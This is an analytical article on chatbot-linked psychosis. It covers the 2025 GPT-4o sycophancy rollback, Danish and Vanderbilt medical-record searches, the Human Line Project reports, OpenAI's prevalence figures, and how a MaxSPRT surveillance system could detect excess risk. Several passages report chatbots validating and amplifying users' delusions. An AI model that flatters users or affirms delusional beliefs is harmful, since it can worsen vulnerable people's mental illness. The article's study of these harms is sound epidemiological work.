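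OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Complaints exposed the model's behaviour over a weekend, faster than any medical record could have, but they did not show whether anyone had become ill.

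In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use changes over time. OpenAI did not announce until October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. Those tests assess a model's replies and do not follow what happens to its users.

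### Searching medical notes for chatbots

Østergaard, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen looked for cases in the records of the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022 and June 2025, these services had contact with 53,974 patients, and staff entered 10.7 million notes. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten variant spellings of each, which ChatGPT had supplied.

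They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently and agreed that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their illness or to feel less lonely.

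Mentions of chatbots grew over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the growth to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. He also believes most cases went undetected, because staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots and the search could find only what was written down.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search covered notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. After screening, 73 patients had both a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. Chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis in 28 of them, and the researchers classed these cases as AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions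 about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another explanation is that doctors take a fuller history from someone who is newly psychotic, and so are more likely to hear about a chatbot. Of the 28, 25 had already taken psychiatric medication, so few had been entirely well before. The raters judged that the chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

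Of the 28 interactions in the notes, 24 were recorded after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4o was responsible. The period after its release made up 57% of the study, so about 16 interactions would have fallen in it if they had been spread evenly, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness were growing. GPT-4o was also no longer the default model for the last months of the study, and the notes mention ChatGPT by name in only 15 cases.

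Both searches began with a suspicion about chatbots. Østergaard had published his two years earlier, and the Vanderbilt clinicians turned to the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Someone has to suspect chatbots before searching 10 million notes for the word "chatbot". If no doctor had asked about chatbots, a keyword search would find nothing, but a scan of linked records would still count the diagnoses.

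A keyword search also cannot show whether psychosis is more common among chatbot users, because it does not count users who stayed well and may miss patients whose notes don't mention their chatbot use.

### Why the published figures cannot confirm one another

The Human Line Project's form received 237 responses. Clinicians analysed the 185 usable ones for *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. The clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 responses, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. Four of the second-hand reports described a suicide. Raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa 0.52), possibly because the accounts were brief.

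Most of the 86 reports that dated the harm placed its onset between April and September 2025. The April update could explain this timing, but so could other factors. ChatGPT also gained a memory of past conversations in April, and its weekly users grew from about 500 million that month to 700 million in July. The form opened in August, so people with recent problems were probably the most likely to fill it in.

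OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 700 million users, that would be about 490,000 people a week.

| Source | Who was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Denmark | 38 patients with possibly harmful chatbot use, 11 of them with delusions | 53,974 psychiatric patients over 33 months | 0.07% |
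| Vanderbilt | 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients over 40 months | 0.013% |
| OpenAI | Users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania | All users active in one week | 0.07% |
| Human Line Project | 185 accounts of harm, 102 with clear delusions | Unknown | None |

The two figures of 0.07% match by coincidence. The Danish figure covers several kinds of harm over almost three years among people already in psychiatric care. OpenAI's figure covers signs of illness among users in general in a single week, whether or not the chatbot contributed. Someone with long-standing schizophrenia who mentions hearing voices while asking for a recipe could count towards OpenAI's figure but would not belong in the Danish one.

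OpenAI's figure also includes false positives, as the company acknowledges. Suppose 0.02% of users really show such signs, and the detection system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. It will flag about 0.07% of users, and only about a quarter of those will be real cases.

OpenAI's estimate of the share of users is five times as large as the 0.013% estimated by Bergson and colleagues, who are therefore wrong to write that their figure "converges" with the company's evidence. OpenAI's other estimate, 0.01%, is closer, but it is a share of messages, and one distressed person can send hundreds. Even identical percentages would not confirm each other unless they described the same kind of people over the same length of time. For a real check, researchers would need to follow the users whom OpenAI's system flags and count how many reach a hospital.

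None of the four sources compares how often chatbot users and non-users develop psychosis, so none can provide a relative risk. No published registry or cohort study appears to have made this comparison as of December 2026. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis. Six are conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated conversations.

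### How much linked data a test would need

An active system would start from the ordinary rate of psychosis. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years (95% interval 22.0 to 31.7).

Suppose analysts had linked chatbot use to health records and ran MaxSPRT, the sequential test used for vaccines, on first diagnoses of psychosis. Kulldorff and Silva give critical values from 3.82 for a plan of 50 expected cases to 4.32 for one of 1,000, so 4 is a reasonable round figure. If E cases are expected without any effect and the true relative risk is RR, the analysts will see RR × E cases on average. The log-likelihood ratio at that count is

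LLR = E × (RR × ln(RR) − RR + 1)

For a relative risk of 1.5, the LLR reaches 4 when

E = 4 / (1.5 × 0.4055 − 0.5) ≈ 37

and it takes 37 / 0.000266, or about 140,000 person-years of chatbot use, to expect 37 cases. The last column of the table applies the same threshold to a comparison of users with an equal number of matched non-users.

| True relative risk | Cases expected | Cases observed | Person-years of use, if the ordinary rate is known | Person-years in each group, if matched |
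|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 21 | 39,000 | 89,000 |
| 1.5 | 37 | 55 | 140,000 | 300,000 |
| 1.2 | 213 | 256 | 800,000 | 1.7 million |
| 1.1 | 826 | 909 | 3.1 million | 6.3 million |

At these sizes, the chance of an alert is only somewhat better than even. For a relative risk of 1.5, Kulldorff and Silva's exact calculations give an 80% chance of an alert if monitoring continues until 50 cases are expected, which takes about 190,000 person-years. The chance rises to 98% with twice as many person-years.

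Even a relative risk of 1.1 would mean about 32,000 extra first episodes a year if it applied to all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

The amounts of data are modest for products this popular. If half the inhabitants of the Central Denmark Region used chatbots, they would accumulate 140,000 person-years of use in about ten weeks, and 3.1 million in about four and a half years. The Danish researchers already had access to the psychiatric records but lacked a list of who had used a chatbot.

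### What a scan would have flagged, and when

AI psychosis has no diagnosis code, so an outcome scan would have to detect an excess among existing diagnoses. The 28 patients at Vanderbilt show how widely the cases might be scattered across those diagnoses.

| Branch of the diagnosis tree | Diagnoses | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | Unspecified psychosis (8), schizophrenia (7), brief psychotic disorder (3), schizophreniform disorder (1) | 19 |
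| Mood disorders | Bipolar disorder with psychotic features (7), major depression with psychotic features (1) | 8 |
| Disorders due to substance use | Substance-induced psychosis (1) | 1 |

No single diagnosis accounts for more than eight patients, but one branch includes 19 of the 28 patients, and an alert would be most likely there. If analysts had also defined a group for psychosis of any kind, it would have included all 28. Such a group would also include mixed cases, such as the patient described in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, whose doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several factors and not the main cause.

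Eleven of the 28 were not in a first episode, so a scan that counted only new diagnoses would probably have missed most of them.

The date of an alert depends mainly on the size of the effect. A hypothetical system might have followed one million ChatGPT users from January 2024, with the ordinary rate of psychosis among them already known. If it scanned all outcomes, it might require an LLR of about 8 for an alert, as the canagliflozin scan did, and reaching 8 takes twice as much data as reaching 4.

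If chatbot use had raised the risk by 50% from the beginning, enough cases to trigger an alert would have accumulated by about mid-April 2024. With a six-month delay in the records, the alert would have come in October 2024, half a year before the GPT-4o update and a year before OpenAI published its estimate. If the relative risk was 1.1, a scan would not reach the threshold until 2030. Even analysts who had read Østergaard's editorial and tested psychosis alone would not have an alert by December 2026.

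The system would probably have missed the April update. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and at the ordinary rate some 33,000 of them would have had a first episode in the following three months. If the update had caused another 1,000, the million linked users would have had two extra cases on top of an expected 67.

Analysts would also have had to decide how long after exposure to look for delusions. Clinicians describe users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, but in the Human Line Project's reports the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. A four-week window after a person's first conversation would therefore miss many suspected cases. It might be better to start the window when a person's use becomes heavy or when the model changes.

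### How a harmless chatbot could raise the same alert

People prone to psychosis may use chatbots differently. Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 for *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. Of the 952 with usable answers, 267 had enough early symptoms to count as at elevated risk. They were no more likely than the rest to have tried generative AI, but their odds of using it intensively, for example several times a day, were 1.7 to 2.6 times as high. They also more often regarded a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner.

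This suggests that a comparison of users with non-users would suffer less from this kind of confounding than a comparison of heavy users with light ones. The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose 28% of users are at elevated risk, as in the survey, and a third of them use chatbots heavily, compared with a fifth of everyone else. About 39% of heavy users will then be at elevated risk, and about 24% of light users. If people at elevated risk develop psychosis ten times as often as others, a harmless chatbot will have an apparent relative risk of

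(0.39 × 10 + 0.61) / (0.24 × 10 + 0.76) ≈ 1.4

MaxSPRT would typically raise an alert after about 200,000 person-years of heavy use.

The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. The symptoms could plausibly have led to the heavy use. People in the early stages of psychosis often look up their strange experiences with a search engine, according to the scoping review, and many may now ask a chatbot.

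Detection bias from publicity could have a similar effect. A linked system would at least avoid the problem Østergaard identified in the Danish notes, because the exposure data would come from the company's logs.

An error in the ordinary rate could also cause an alert. If analysts assumed a rate of 26.6 per 100,000 but the true rate among users were 31.7, the top of Jongsma and colleagues' range, a harmless chatbot would appear to raise the risk by 19% and would trigger an alert after about 870,000 person-years. The real uncertainty is larger, because rates vary widely between places, and studies based on population registers found schizophrenia 2.5 times as often as studies that counted patients when they first sought care. Analysts should therefore take the expected rate from the same records that supply the cases and adjust it for age and for sex, since men develop psychotic disorders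 1.44 times as often as women.

Calibration against negative controls would reveal some of these biases, but probably not the one caused by the habits of people at risk, because it is so specific to psychosis. In the example of heavy and light users, that bias cannot produce a relative risk above 0.39 / 0.24, or about 1.6, however much more often people at elevated risk fall ill. A measured relative risk of 2 would therefore need some further explanation, whereas the bias alone could account for 1.1. Three million more person-years would make an estimate of 1.1 more precise but would not rule out the bias.

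To detect an effect that small, a developer could randomly assign some users to a version trained to challenge delusional beliefs, keep others on the current version, and link both groups to hospital records. If the risk with the current version were 1.1 times the risk with the new one, each group would need roughly 6.3 million person-years, or about 0.5% of ChatGPT's users for a year.
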